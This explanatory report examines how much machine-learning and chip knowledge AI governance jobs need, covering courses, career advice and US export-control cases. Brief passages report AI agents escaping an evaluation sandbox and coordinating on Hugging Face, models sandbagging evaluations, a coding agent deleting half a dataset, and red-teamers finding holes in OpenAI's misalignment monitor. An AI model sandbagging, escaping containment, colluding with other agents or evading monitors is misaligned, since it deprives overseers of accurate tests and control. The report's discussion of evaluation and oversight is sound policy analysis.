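# How Much Machine Learning and Hardware Knowledge AI Governance and Policy Work Requires

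## Levels of technical knowledge and the training behind them

AI governance is the work of deciding how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. People in the field draft bills, test models, advise ministers, enforce export controls on chips and run courses for new staff. Nearly all of them have to handle technical claims at some point, such as what a new model can do or how many chips a country can buy. They disagree about how much machine learning and hardware knowledge this requires, so newcomers immediately get conflicting advice. One free course takes 40 hours and requires no technical background, while other advice suggests a computer science degree or several years in the chip industry. They disagree partly because "technical knowledge" can mean knowing what a chatbot learned from or being able to design the processor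 that runs it.

Five organisations shape much of the advice:

- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation with a fellowship whose alumni, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, work in government bodies, AI companies and civil society.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank, with publications such as *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, which compares long-range plans for the arrival of powerful AI.
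- 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that publishes career advice, including reviews of careers in AI policy.
- BlueDot Impact is a non-profit, founded in 2022, that runs free online courses on AI safety and governance.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places people with scientific and technical expertise in US policy jobs through fellowships.

These five sources are connected, so any agreement among them is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. BlueDot Impact, on the page for its *Frontier AI Governance* course, lists the other four among the employers of its alumni, and GovAI experts helped design the curriculum of a predecessor, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*.

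### The technical ideas that policy uses

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside that function, often hundreds of billions of them, and they define how the model behaves (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Training is the search for good values for these numbers. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. When a company publishes its model's weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model too, for a customer service bot or, as Petropoulos and colleagues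 warn, for an automated cyberattack.

Buchanan, in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, sorted the inputs to machine learning into algorithms, data and compute. Compute is processing power, and it is the easiest of these to count. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. For chatbot-style models a good rule of thumb for the training total is

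C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its guess, and in about four more operations while the software works out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak rating of Nvidia's H100, would take 500 years over it. Ten thousand such chips would take 18 days.

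Lawmakers have used this total as a rough measure of how capable a model may be, and therefore how risky. LCFI's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* gives two examples, the EU AI Act and the 2023 US executive order (since revoked). Both set thresholds above which a model faces extra scrutiny.

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of these operations in parallel, but their usefulness also depends on their memory and the links between them. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Engineers must therefore split the model across chips, which exchange intermediate results at every step over links called the interconnect. Each chip also has to fetch parameters from the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor before it can use them. If the links or the memory are slow, even fast arithmetic units sit idle.

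Compute governance is policy that acts on AI through these chips and the data centres that house them. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues for this approach on the grounds that chips are physical objects a government can count or withhold, and that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of them, which a company would struggle to buy or run in secret. The supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

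An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are harder to interpret than exam results, for several reasons covered in *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety. Testers cannot easily prove that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt might bring it out. A model may also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. Companies also have an incentive to present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

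### Four levels

The field has no agreed scale of technical knowledge, so this report uses its own four levels. A person can be at different levels in different subjects. For example, in *Governance Course—Week 1 Reflections*, a student who had already taken MIT's graduate deep learning course planned to skim the technical details of a governance syllabus, but was working through it to get better at governance.

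Basic literacy (Level 1) means being able to explain correctly what a model, training, compute and an evaluation are. For example, a legislative aide at this level who reads a bill with a threshold in FLOP knows that the figure is a total over all of training. The aide will catch a draft that confuses it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Someone with no preparation will probably miss the error, because the usual abbreviations differ by one letter.

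At reading fluency (Level 2) a person can follow a machine learning paper, a chip specification or an evaluation report and question its claims. A system card, the report a developer publishes about its own new model, is a good test of this skill. Six days after it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the section on alignment to clarify which of its tests it had constructed after training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A fluent reader would have raised both points unprompted. If a developer had the tests during training, a good score may show only that the model learned to pass them. A person with basic literacy knows what an evaluation is, but would probably conclude from a result with no failures that the model has no problems. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers,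 reduces the skill to asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim.

Working skill (Level 3) is the ability to program, run experiments or analyse data on AI systems. Suppose a company reports that its model fails at some dangerous task. A fluent reader may suspect that the testers gave the model too few attempts or poor tools, but cannot check. A person with working skill can rerun the test with more attempts and better tools, and report how much the score changes.

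Specialist depth (Level 4) takes years of study or practice in one field, such as chip design, information security or model evaluation. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a job that needed it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety prompts without revealing them to Google, and Google did not want to hand over the weights. The prompts and weights both went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a sealed area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof of which code the machine is running, let the parties approve that code beforehand, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run. Many people with working skill could have sent the prompts and scored the replies, but judging whether the enclave leaks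 takes a specialist.

### What courses, degrees and jobs provide

Training for the lower levels takes time but little money. BlueDot offers a short introduction, AI Foundations, along with the governance course and *Technical AI Safety*. Universities also offer free introductions, such as the one described in the University of Bristol's *Free distance learning course demystifies the world of AI*. The table compares these with degrees and industry experience. Its last column is a judgement based on the content of each option, and no provider promises it.

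| Training | Time | Price | Needed to start | Level it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundations (BlueDot Impact) | 2 hours | Free | School mathematics | Basic literacy |
| AI Fundamentals (University of Bristol) | About 12 hours over four weeks | Free | No mathematics or coding | Basic literacy |
| Frontier AI Governance (BlueDot Impact) | 40 hours, in six days or six weeks | Free | No technical qualification | Start of reading fluency, for evaluation reports |
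| Technical AI Safety (BlueDot Impact) | 30 hours, in six days or six weeks | Free | The content of AI Foundations | Start of reading fluency, for safety research |
| Bachelor's degree in computer science | 3–4 years | From almost no tuition at German public universities to over $60,000 a year at some private US ones | School mathematics | Working skill |
| Master's degree in machine learning | 1–2 years | Same wide range | Usually a quantitative first degree | Working skill, more securely |
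| Industry or doctoral research | Often 5 years or more | Usually paid | Usually a degree | Specialist depth in one field |

AI Foundations covers gradient descent, the three inputs to AI, and how developers train and fine-tune language models, with extra exercises for those who want the mathematics. It takes two hours, which is about the minimum for this material, and BlueDot's summary is loose in places. For example, BlueDot lists as a takeaway that gradient descent optimises a network's "reward function". In the main stage of training, gradient descent reduces an error, and rewards are used only in reinforcement learning, which usually comes later. This mistake matters little to a beginner at first. BlueDot also has a 90-minute introduction for the general public, *The Future of AI*, but it is about where AI is heading and how to contribute, so it is a poor substitute for AI Foundations.

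Many people enter the field through BlueDot's governance course. The *Canadian AI Policy Course*, for example, treats it as enough background. BlueDot's course has six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* covers the state of the frontier, institutions, rival proposals, an "intelligence explosion", contested questions and the student's own career, but it has no unit on how models or chips work.

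The course does train reading fluency for one kind of document, by giving students practice in questioning what they read. In the first unit they read about an incident of June and July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox of a cyber evaluation and coordinated with one another on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, they compare an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with the system card that OpenAI published afterwards, and note what METR left unresolved and where OpenAI's wording is vague. Then they write a 250-word briefing on the incident for a congressional staffer, a policy lead at a rival company or a journalist. Later, in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, they read OpenAI's figures on how much AI speeds up its research, including the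 methods appendix, and ask how the company chose the tasks.

The course covers chips much less. The standard 2024 paper on compute governance is optional reading in the third unit. Yet the fifth unit's core reading on open-weight models includes a paper on how decentralised training, which is spread across many scattered machines, erodes compute governance, and BlueDot's introduction to that topic mentions "70B+ models" and "a single H100" without explaining either term. A student who skipped the optional paper therefore reads about how compute governance is eroded before reading the case for it.

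Earlier versions had more of this material. In 2023, the main readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* included a primer on AI chips and an introduction to compute governance. The 2024–25 course opened with a unit called "How AI Systems Work", whose core readings took two hours and ten minutes, though by then the pieces on compute trends and Nvidia were optional. The current course has dropped that unit too, probably because BlueDot expects students to learn the basics elsewhere. AI Foundations exists for that purpose, but BlueDot does not require it for the governance course, so a student could finish all 40 hours and be able to analyze a system card without knowing what a parameter is. By contrast, the first learning objective of Stanford's AI governance course is to explain how developers train, evaluate and deploy AI systems.

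The Technical AI Safety course fills part of the gap. It covers training models on human feedback, interpretability (the study of how models work internally), evaluations, and methods for controlling models that may not be trustworthy. Its listed topics do not include hardware. BlueDot Impact recommends the course to policy professionals who need "deep technical grounding", which overstates what 30 hours of reading and discussion can provide. The course should make safety papers much easier to follow, but it will not prepare someone to run experiments, and the follow-up project course requires coding experience.

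Most people still need a degree or long practice to reach working skill. A computer science bachelor's typically covers programming, algorithms, probability and some computer architecture, but often leaves machine learning to electives. A master's can focus on machine learning. These degrees rarely cover the economics of chip factories or the wording of export rules, which people tend to learn at work.

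Two former students quoted by AI Safety Fundamentals took very different routes into government AI work after the same 12-week governance course. Matthew Bradbury, an economist, called the course the first step towards a job as a senior AI risk analyst in the UK government. Alexandra Souly left a job, returned to university to study AI and did an internship at a research centre before joining the technical staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Course providers choose their own testimonials, so these two don't show how likely other students are to get similar jobs.

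### The main kinds of job

Six kinds of work make up most of the field, and they draw on technical knowledge in different ways.

- Policy researchers at think tanks and universities work out what governments or companies should do, and publish the reasoning.
- Legislative and ministry staff brief a politician or minister and draft text, usually at speed. BlueDot's briefing exercise allows its imaginary congressional staffer five minutes to read.
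- Regulators write detailed rules, demand information from companies and decide whether a company has complied.
- Evaluators test models and the safeguards around them. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour, and found a number of new vulnerabilities.
- Compute specialists work on chips, data centres and export controls. In the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, one proposal is a registry of everyone who holds more than 5,000 chips, which cloud providers could help to enforce.
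- Programme and communications staff run fellowships, courses and grants, or explain the subject to the public.

Evaluators and compute specialists do much of what the field calls technical AI governance, meaning analysis and tools that help decision-makers see where to act, choose measures and enforce them. Some of their work overlaps with bridge roles, which involve explaining technical matters to decision-makers and policy aims to technical staff. METR's president, Chris Painter, did this kind of work when he gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on incidents with AI agents. Policy aims should also affect what evaluators test, according to *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, by an evaluator from the think tank RAND. An evaluation meant for policymakers has to concern something they already care about and can act on, for example through export controls or the Biological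 Weapons Convention, even if that means passing over the capability that worries the evaluator most.

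## What practitioners and career advisers argue

Most advice on this question comes from people who work in AI governance or help others get into it. They recommend anything from a few evenings of reading to several years in the chip industry, and often don't make clear which jobs they have in mind. Their disagreement is much smaller once it is clear which of the four levels each of them means.

### Reading a little below the surface

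Jamie Bernardi suggested one of the lowest requirements for technical knowledge. Writing as Jamie B on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in the field post, he asked whether AI governance work requires a technical background and answered "I think no, not really". Bernardi had been a machine learning engineer and, briefly, a researcher before he co-founded BlueDot Impact. The post is undated, but its place among his other comments puts it between September 2023 and spring 2024, when he was moving into governance himself. IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi* lists a GovAI fellowship in winter 2024 and a later one at IAPS.

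He warned that he was not justifying many of his claims, but he gave a reason for the main one. He thought the useful things to know are how AI companies train, test and deploy their models, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. An online machine learning course teaches none of this. He recommended having a few engineer friends and asking them what a day at a lab is like, or taking a job at a lab, which takes more effort.

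This complaint about courses is fair, but it shows only that a course is not enough. Someone drafting a rule on safety testing has to know how long before a release a company runs its tests, and won't learn that from a lecture on gradient descent. But a newcomer who doesn't know what training is will not get much out of a friend's account of a training run. Bernardi already had that knowledge and may underrate it, having learned it years ago.

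Bernardi also wanted policy people to read a little "below the surface" of technical buzzwords. For example, he thought a policymaker should be able to read a few papers on watermarking, which means marking a model's output so that others can tell an AI produced it, and learn what it is and that no reliable method existed at the time. This is harder than it sounds, because researchers who propose a watermark usually report that it works. To conclude that none works reliably, a reader has to compare the tests and notice which attacks each team left out. In this report's terms, Bernardi was asking for reading fluency on whatever topic a policymaker is handling that week, and he thought they could do without working skill.

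*Techies Wanted*, an appeal to engineers to consider governance careers, recounts a second-hand story that supports his view that a little technical knowledge can matter a great deal. An influential policymaker did not know that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute used to train it. After learning this, the policymaker came to support restricting the open release of some models. Anyone with basic technical literacy can follow the arithmetic in five minutes. By the 6 × N × D rule, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original training run on 15 trillion tokens took 150,000 times as much.

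The policymaker's problem was not knowing there was anything to ask. People can't look up a fact they don't know they are missing, which is the best argument for having someone nearby who knows more than the minimum.

### Modest credentials and the bridge role

80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *Technical governance*, says that many roles require less technical expertise than people assume, and that even a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning often turns out to be highly valued in Washington. This seems at odds with its list of skills for "pretty much any technical governance role": comfort with numbers, enough understanding of AI to follow research papers, programming (especially in machine learning), and the ability to explain all this to people without a technical background.

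The claims are compatible if the comparison is with AI research. 80,000 Hours was addressing technical people who had never considered governance, many of whom probably imagine that they would need a doctorate or a job at a frontier lab. They need working skill, but specialist depth is optional. The skills list includes that requirement only for technical governance, which is one part of the field. Still, a history graduate could easily misread "lower than people often assume" as permission to skip the programming.

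80,000 Hours makes an exception for people with substantial skills in other relevant areas, who can do some technical governance jobs with much less technical depth. It does not say which jobs, but technical advising in government is a likely candidate, since the review separately describes it as requiring less expertise than many people imagine.

The claim about credentials predates the review. *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, published by 80,000 Hours in early 2024, attributed it to conversations with experts working in Washington. Those experts were describing what employers value, which differs from what the work requires. An employer, such as a senator's office, may value a degree because few applicants have one or because its holder seems easier to trust. If many more computer scientists moved to Washington, the degree would impress fewer people, but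 the job would require the same knowledge. 80,000 Hours also warns that some of these roles are less technical than they sound and involve more writing and talking than building.

Several of the experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted stressed the bridge role. One of the review's examples is explaining to a senator's staffer what a compute threshold means in practice. Giving the definition takes only basic literacy, but the staffer might then ask whether a company could stay under the threshold by fine-tuning an old model instead of training a new one. The answer depends on how the rule counts the original training run and how much capability fine-tuning can add. Memorizing the definition isn't enough to answer this question, but someone who reads papers on the subject can at least say what is known.

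Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, described policymakers setting goals and technical experts working out which are feasible, with each side needing to hear from the other. Someone who works between them therefore has to understand politics as well as the technology. Advisers disagree about how much political skill this takes. *Techies Wanted* says that most of the roles it covers require neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills, while 80,000 Hours considers political and bureaucratic skills as important as technical ones for policy work. 80,000 Hours is more convincing on staff jobs, because someone who can't keep a busy official's attention will not get to explain anything. The claim in *Techies Wanted* is more plausible for research posts, which make up a large part of what it describes.

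### Where years of experience matter

Compute governance requires much more technical knowledge. Erich Grunewald wrote 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* as a contractor; he was then an associate researcher at IAPS working on compute governance, according to its *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. He accepted that researchers on other topics can pick up some hardware knowledge as they work, but argued that the kind of expertise the field most lacks comes only after some years of studying or working with hardware.

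His list of open problems makes this plausible. It includes determining whether mechanisms built into chips could help enforce rules on AI, and building prototypes of new security features. Suppose a government wants every exported chip to report how its owner uses it. Someone has to judge whether an owner with physical access and a large budget could make the chip send false reports. That judgment requires knowledge of chip architecture, hardware security and cryptography, and a policy analyst could not make it from reading papers on compute governance alone.

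Grunewald expected the returns to further hardware expertise to diminish more steeply in grantmaking, field-building and research on topics that are not mainly about hardware. He also suggested that specialists could stay in industry and answer researchers' questions on the side. A single chip designer could then provide detailed hardware knowledge to a dozen generalists, provided the generalists know enough to ask good questions and notice when an answer doesn't fit the policy.

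His figures on how few such people existed are now out of date. In mid-2023 he counted roughly 3 to 12 full-time equivalents forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and another 10 to 20 on other compute governance projects. He asked around and tallied people he knew, including only those whose motive was to reduce existential risk. Two years later Lennart Heim, a compute researcher at RAND, guessed in *Day 2 Opening Remarks* (2025) that 200 or 300 people were present at a meeting on technical AI policy in Washington. He recalled that the subject had been a niche when he started four or five years earlier. The numbers are not comparable, since Heim was estimating an audience drawn from all of technical governance, but the field had grown.

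Heim nevertheless thought there were "not that many adults in the room". He cited the panic over DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheaply trained model led many people to decide that compute no longer mattered. He conceded that he might be biased because he works on compute.

Much of the work Heim praised does not take a chip designer. His own career in the field began with a graph showing that the compute used to train AI systems was doubling every six months. He called this sort of trend-spotting "really, really basic", but it is also very useful. At that rate, a legal threshold set at ten times the largest existing training run would last about 20 months before an ordinary new model crossed it. A person with working skill could produce the graph, and one with reading fluency could see what it means for the threshold. Some of the other contributions he wanted were legal, such as finding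 a way to get power plants approved faster. He appealed to engineers only for verification, meaning technical ways to check what AI companies and other countries are doing, where specialist depth is indispensable.

Heim's "adults" therefore seem to be people who can work through a technical claim carefully before reacting to it. This requirement is weaker than Grunewald's and applies to many more jobs. Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, reported a shortage of technical researchers with the rarer ability to take on a question before anyone has made it precise, such as how good decentralised training will get. These researchers need both technical expertise and a sense of which version of the question matters to policy.

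80,000 Hours lists information security alongside hardware as a subject where deep expertise is unusually valuable for governance. That expertise need not be in programming. *Techies Wanted* points out that protecting a model also involves guarding buildings and vetting staff, and that software engineering would often be irrelevant to both.

### Building tools instead of taking policy jobs

Some people who build evaluation software argue that engineers should stay in engineering and build technology that makes governance possible, either by measuring something nobody could measure before or by making it cheaper for companies to behave well. They think safety work inside an AI company does little to change the commercial pressures on that company, while an engineer who moves into policy gives up a rare skill to compete with experienced political operators.

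Regulation in other industries has relied on better measurement. Oil and gas sites leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the EU later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Fuel-economy standards for cars depended on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates the road and gives regulators a repeatable test. The equivalent in AI would be evaluations that different developers can run in the same way and at low cost. METR often spends person-months on a single suite of tests, partly because its staff must pay people to attempt the same tasks and must read many runs by hand.

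Technology can also reduce a policy's drawbacks. If governments restricted the release of model weights, outside researchers would lose much of their ability to study how models work. *Techies Wanted* argues that a platform for running experiments on a model without downloading it would preserve part of that research and so make the restriction easier to accept. Heim made a similar case for verification, arguing that trusting the mathematics is sometimes better than trusting people.

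There are good objections to this. A tool has no effect until someone with authority uses it, and in the methane case officials still had to write the standard. Builders also have to ask who will use what they make. Software that tracks large training runs could help a careful regulator or a government that wants to watch its critics, and an engineer who ignores the difference leaves a policy decision to someone else. Pursuing a perfect tool can even hinder policy. During negotiations over the nuclear test ban treaty, engineers reportedly insisted on a more exact monitoring system than the parties required, which helped the treaty's opponents argue that its guarantees were too weak.

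A measurement may also reassure people about the wrong thing. A chatbot can explain clearly why it answered as it did, but that explanation is just more generated text, and an auditor cannot use it to trace what happened inside the model. A benchmark that rewarded clear explanations would make such a system look accountable. Heim admitted a similar limit when he said that being a good AI system is "not a technical property".

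Despite these objections, the argument still holds for people who already have working skill or specialist depth and would be bored or ineffective in a ministry. But the objections suggest that tool-builders also need to understand policy. *Techies Wanted* warns that people who don't understand what a policy is for may drift into neighbouring research that does nothing to make the policy cheaper. The argument offers generalists little except a reason to learn enough to judge whether an impressive tool is useful.

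### AI assistants and the need to program

Coding agents, which write and run programs on instruction, have complicated the advice to learn programming. In *The train has left the station*, a 2026 Brookings commentary, a group of social scientists described what they did with such agents in one month. They turned a rough implementation of a statistical method into a documented software package in just over a day. In under an hour, they produced a twenty-page analysis, with charts, of how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They also built a pilot study of which political prompts language models refuse to answer, covering five models and five languages.

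That last project is close to what an AI policy researcher might want to do, and until recently it would have required solid working skill. The Brookings commentators conclude that a lack of engineering talent now limits social scientists far less, but they were already experienced researchers who knew what a sound analysis looks like. They also report that users spend much more time reviewing output and that their own skills may fade. One agent deleted half of a dataset while supposedly tidying the file. Its user later recovered the data, but someone who never looks at row counts might not have noticed the loss.

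Larger studies, several of them summarised in *Who the Agent Rewards*, suggest that the benefit depends on the kind of tool. Among 5,179 customer support workers, a chat assistant raised output by 14% overall and by about 30% for novices, while skilled workers gained little. Agents seem to have helped skilled people more. In Anthropic's June 2026 data on about 235,000 people, novices had verified success in 15% of their coding sessions, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or above. When the work ran into trouble, about 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of the others. The gap may not be purely an effect of skill, since novices may choose different tasks, and agents have improved since then.

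None of this research looked at AI policy staff. The most plausible reading is that agents make it easier to produce an analysis and more important to be able to judge one. For someone who wants to do occasional data work in a think tank, a semester of statistics and experimental design is now probably worth more than a semester of programming syntax. Evaluators, however, have to find the errors in their own test code, whether a person or an agent wrote it, because their results can decide whether a company releases a model.

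### The interests behind the advice

These advisers were mostly addressing people they hoped to encourage. Bernardi reassured forum readers who worried that they lacked the background, while Heim spoke to an audience that included hardware engineers. 80,000 Hours wants technical people to consider a career they may have dismissed. Given these different audiences, it is unsurprising that the three recommended different amounts of study.

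Several of them also gain when people follow the advice. Bernardi's organisation was recruiting students for its governance courses. 80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's current course. Its list of top organisations for this career also includes Coefficient Giving, which it discloses is its main funder. Heim commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours review, so those two sources are not independent of each other.

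The people giving advice are mostly those who succeeded in the field. David Conrad, a guest on BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories*, is a partial exception. He came from the startup world and spoke about how hard it was to find meaningful AI policy work without a technical background. He eventually chose to help other people into the field instead of doing policy directly. One case is not enough to establish that a technical background would have changed the outcome, and none of the advisers compared people who studied more with people who studied less.

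Practitioners and career advisers are more reliable on what the jobs are like, especially when they admit something that could put recruits off, because an organisation trying to fill these jobs has no reason to invent drawbacks. 80,000 Hours tells readers that becoming a hardware expert will not suit most people, and that it was unclear in 2023 whether the US government would want to hire such experts. In the newer review, it says that policy work pays much less than industry and that the gap widens with seniority.

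## Policies that turned on a technical detail

Career advisers can only estimate how much knowledge a job requires. Policies that depended on a single technical detail allow a more direct check, because the detail shows what someone needed to know to get it right. In some of these cases, though, officials had access to that knowledge but put speed or politics first, so a course in machine learning would not have changed their decisions.

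### The chip export rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A chip needed a licence, which the bureau would usually refuse, if it met both of these conditions:

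- The chip's processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions.

Multiplying operations per second by their bit length puts 8-bit, 16-bit and other arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

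Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second according to Nvidia's specifications. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many of the zeros. A technical note in the rule excludes the sparse figure, and a reader who missed the note would calculate a score twice as high.

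Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800. It had the same processing score of 4,992, but Nvidia had cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it outside the rule.

The slower links had relatively little effect on training speed. If a cluster of A100s spends 80% of each training step calculating and 20% waiting for data from other chips, cutting the link speed by a third makes the wait 50% longer but the whole step only 10% longer. Engineers can often reduce that delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit. The bureau itself later concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to an analysis of the revised rule by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

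Someone with reading fluency could have found the weakness in the draft. If a rule covers only chips that meet two conditions, a chipmaker can avoid it by changing whichever is cheaper to change, and the A100 was exactly at the threshold for one of them. Estimating how much a slower link hurts training is harder and takes at least working skill, preferably with experience of running large clusters.

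The bureau did have access to such people. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had consulted its technical advisory committees before October 2022 but had needed to act quickly. It argued that delaying the rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The link condition exempted gaming chips, which have fast arithmetic but no such links, and this was probably deliberate. The bureau has not published its committees' advice, so it is unclear whether anyone predicted the A800. Most likely, officials knew the rule was rough and preferred to fix it later.

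### The 2023 revision and the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link condition. A data-centre chip now needed a regular licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. CSET suggested that officials may have added it because they worried that Chinese companies would buy more of the weaker chips, and because lowering the score threshold alone would also have caught old data-centre chips and gaming chips. Newer chips fit more processing into each square millimetre, so density helps to separate them from old ones.

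The bureau added a band below these limits for chips that needed only an expedited licence for China. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip qualified if it had a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The table applies both rules to four Nvidia chips. The scores and densities are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications, or from widely reported ones for the H20.

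| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the revision. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, 32 points below the expedited band. Its density is 2.9, under the other limit of 3.2. Nvidia again built a chip to fit the rule, but this time it had to give up most of the processing speed.

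The H20 was still very useful for running models, because neither measure in the new rule counts memory speed. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory for every token. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 reads 3,350 and can produce at most 48, although its processing score is almost seven times as high. (With many users at once, the H100's faster arithmetic counts for much more.)

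Noticing this in 2023 would have taken specialist knowledge, or at least a conversation with someone whose job is running models. Missing it was not simply an error, because the bureau's stated concern was the training of advanced models. Running them became a larger share of the computing work later, as developers began to let models reason at length before answering.

The next two decisions about the H20 were political, and the chip did not change between them. The Trump administration halted exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

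### The rules in late 2026

The US government has since loosened the controls on selling chips to China while tightening those on renting them. The first change came in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the original limit. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect through case-by-case review. Its conditions include capping shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having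 US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Renting chips was a much older gap in the export rules. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in a data centre abroad. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to a January 2009 legal opinion, in which the bureau decided that export rules did not cover cloud computing. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. CSET identified the problem in its analysis of the 2023 revision and expected the government to address it within about a year. According to 80,000 Hours, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but a House vote alone does not change the law.

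The change came through a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power with a total processing score above 12 million to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some US companies. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had already declined to enforce.

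Twelve million points equals about 760 H100s. If each sustains the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used earlier, that many chips could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about eight months. A data centre just below the limit could still give Chinese customers enough compute for a large model, though not one at the frontier. This calculation requires reading fluency, and a legislative aide might want to see it before the comment period closes in January 2027.

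The gap lasted so long because of an old legal interpretation and the time it took to agree on a replacement. Lack of technical knowledge cannot explain the delay, since anyone with basic literacy can understand that a rented chip does the same work as an imported one. Even when the replacement came, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

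### Training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models deserve extra scrutiny. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents.

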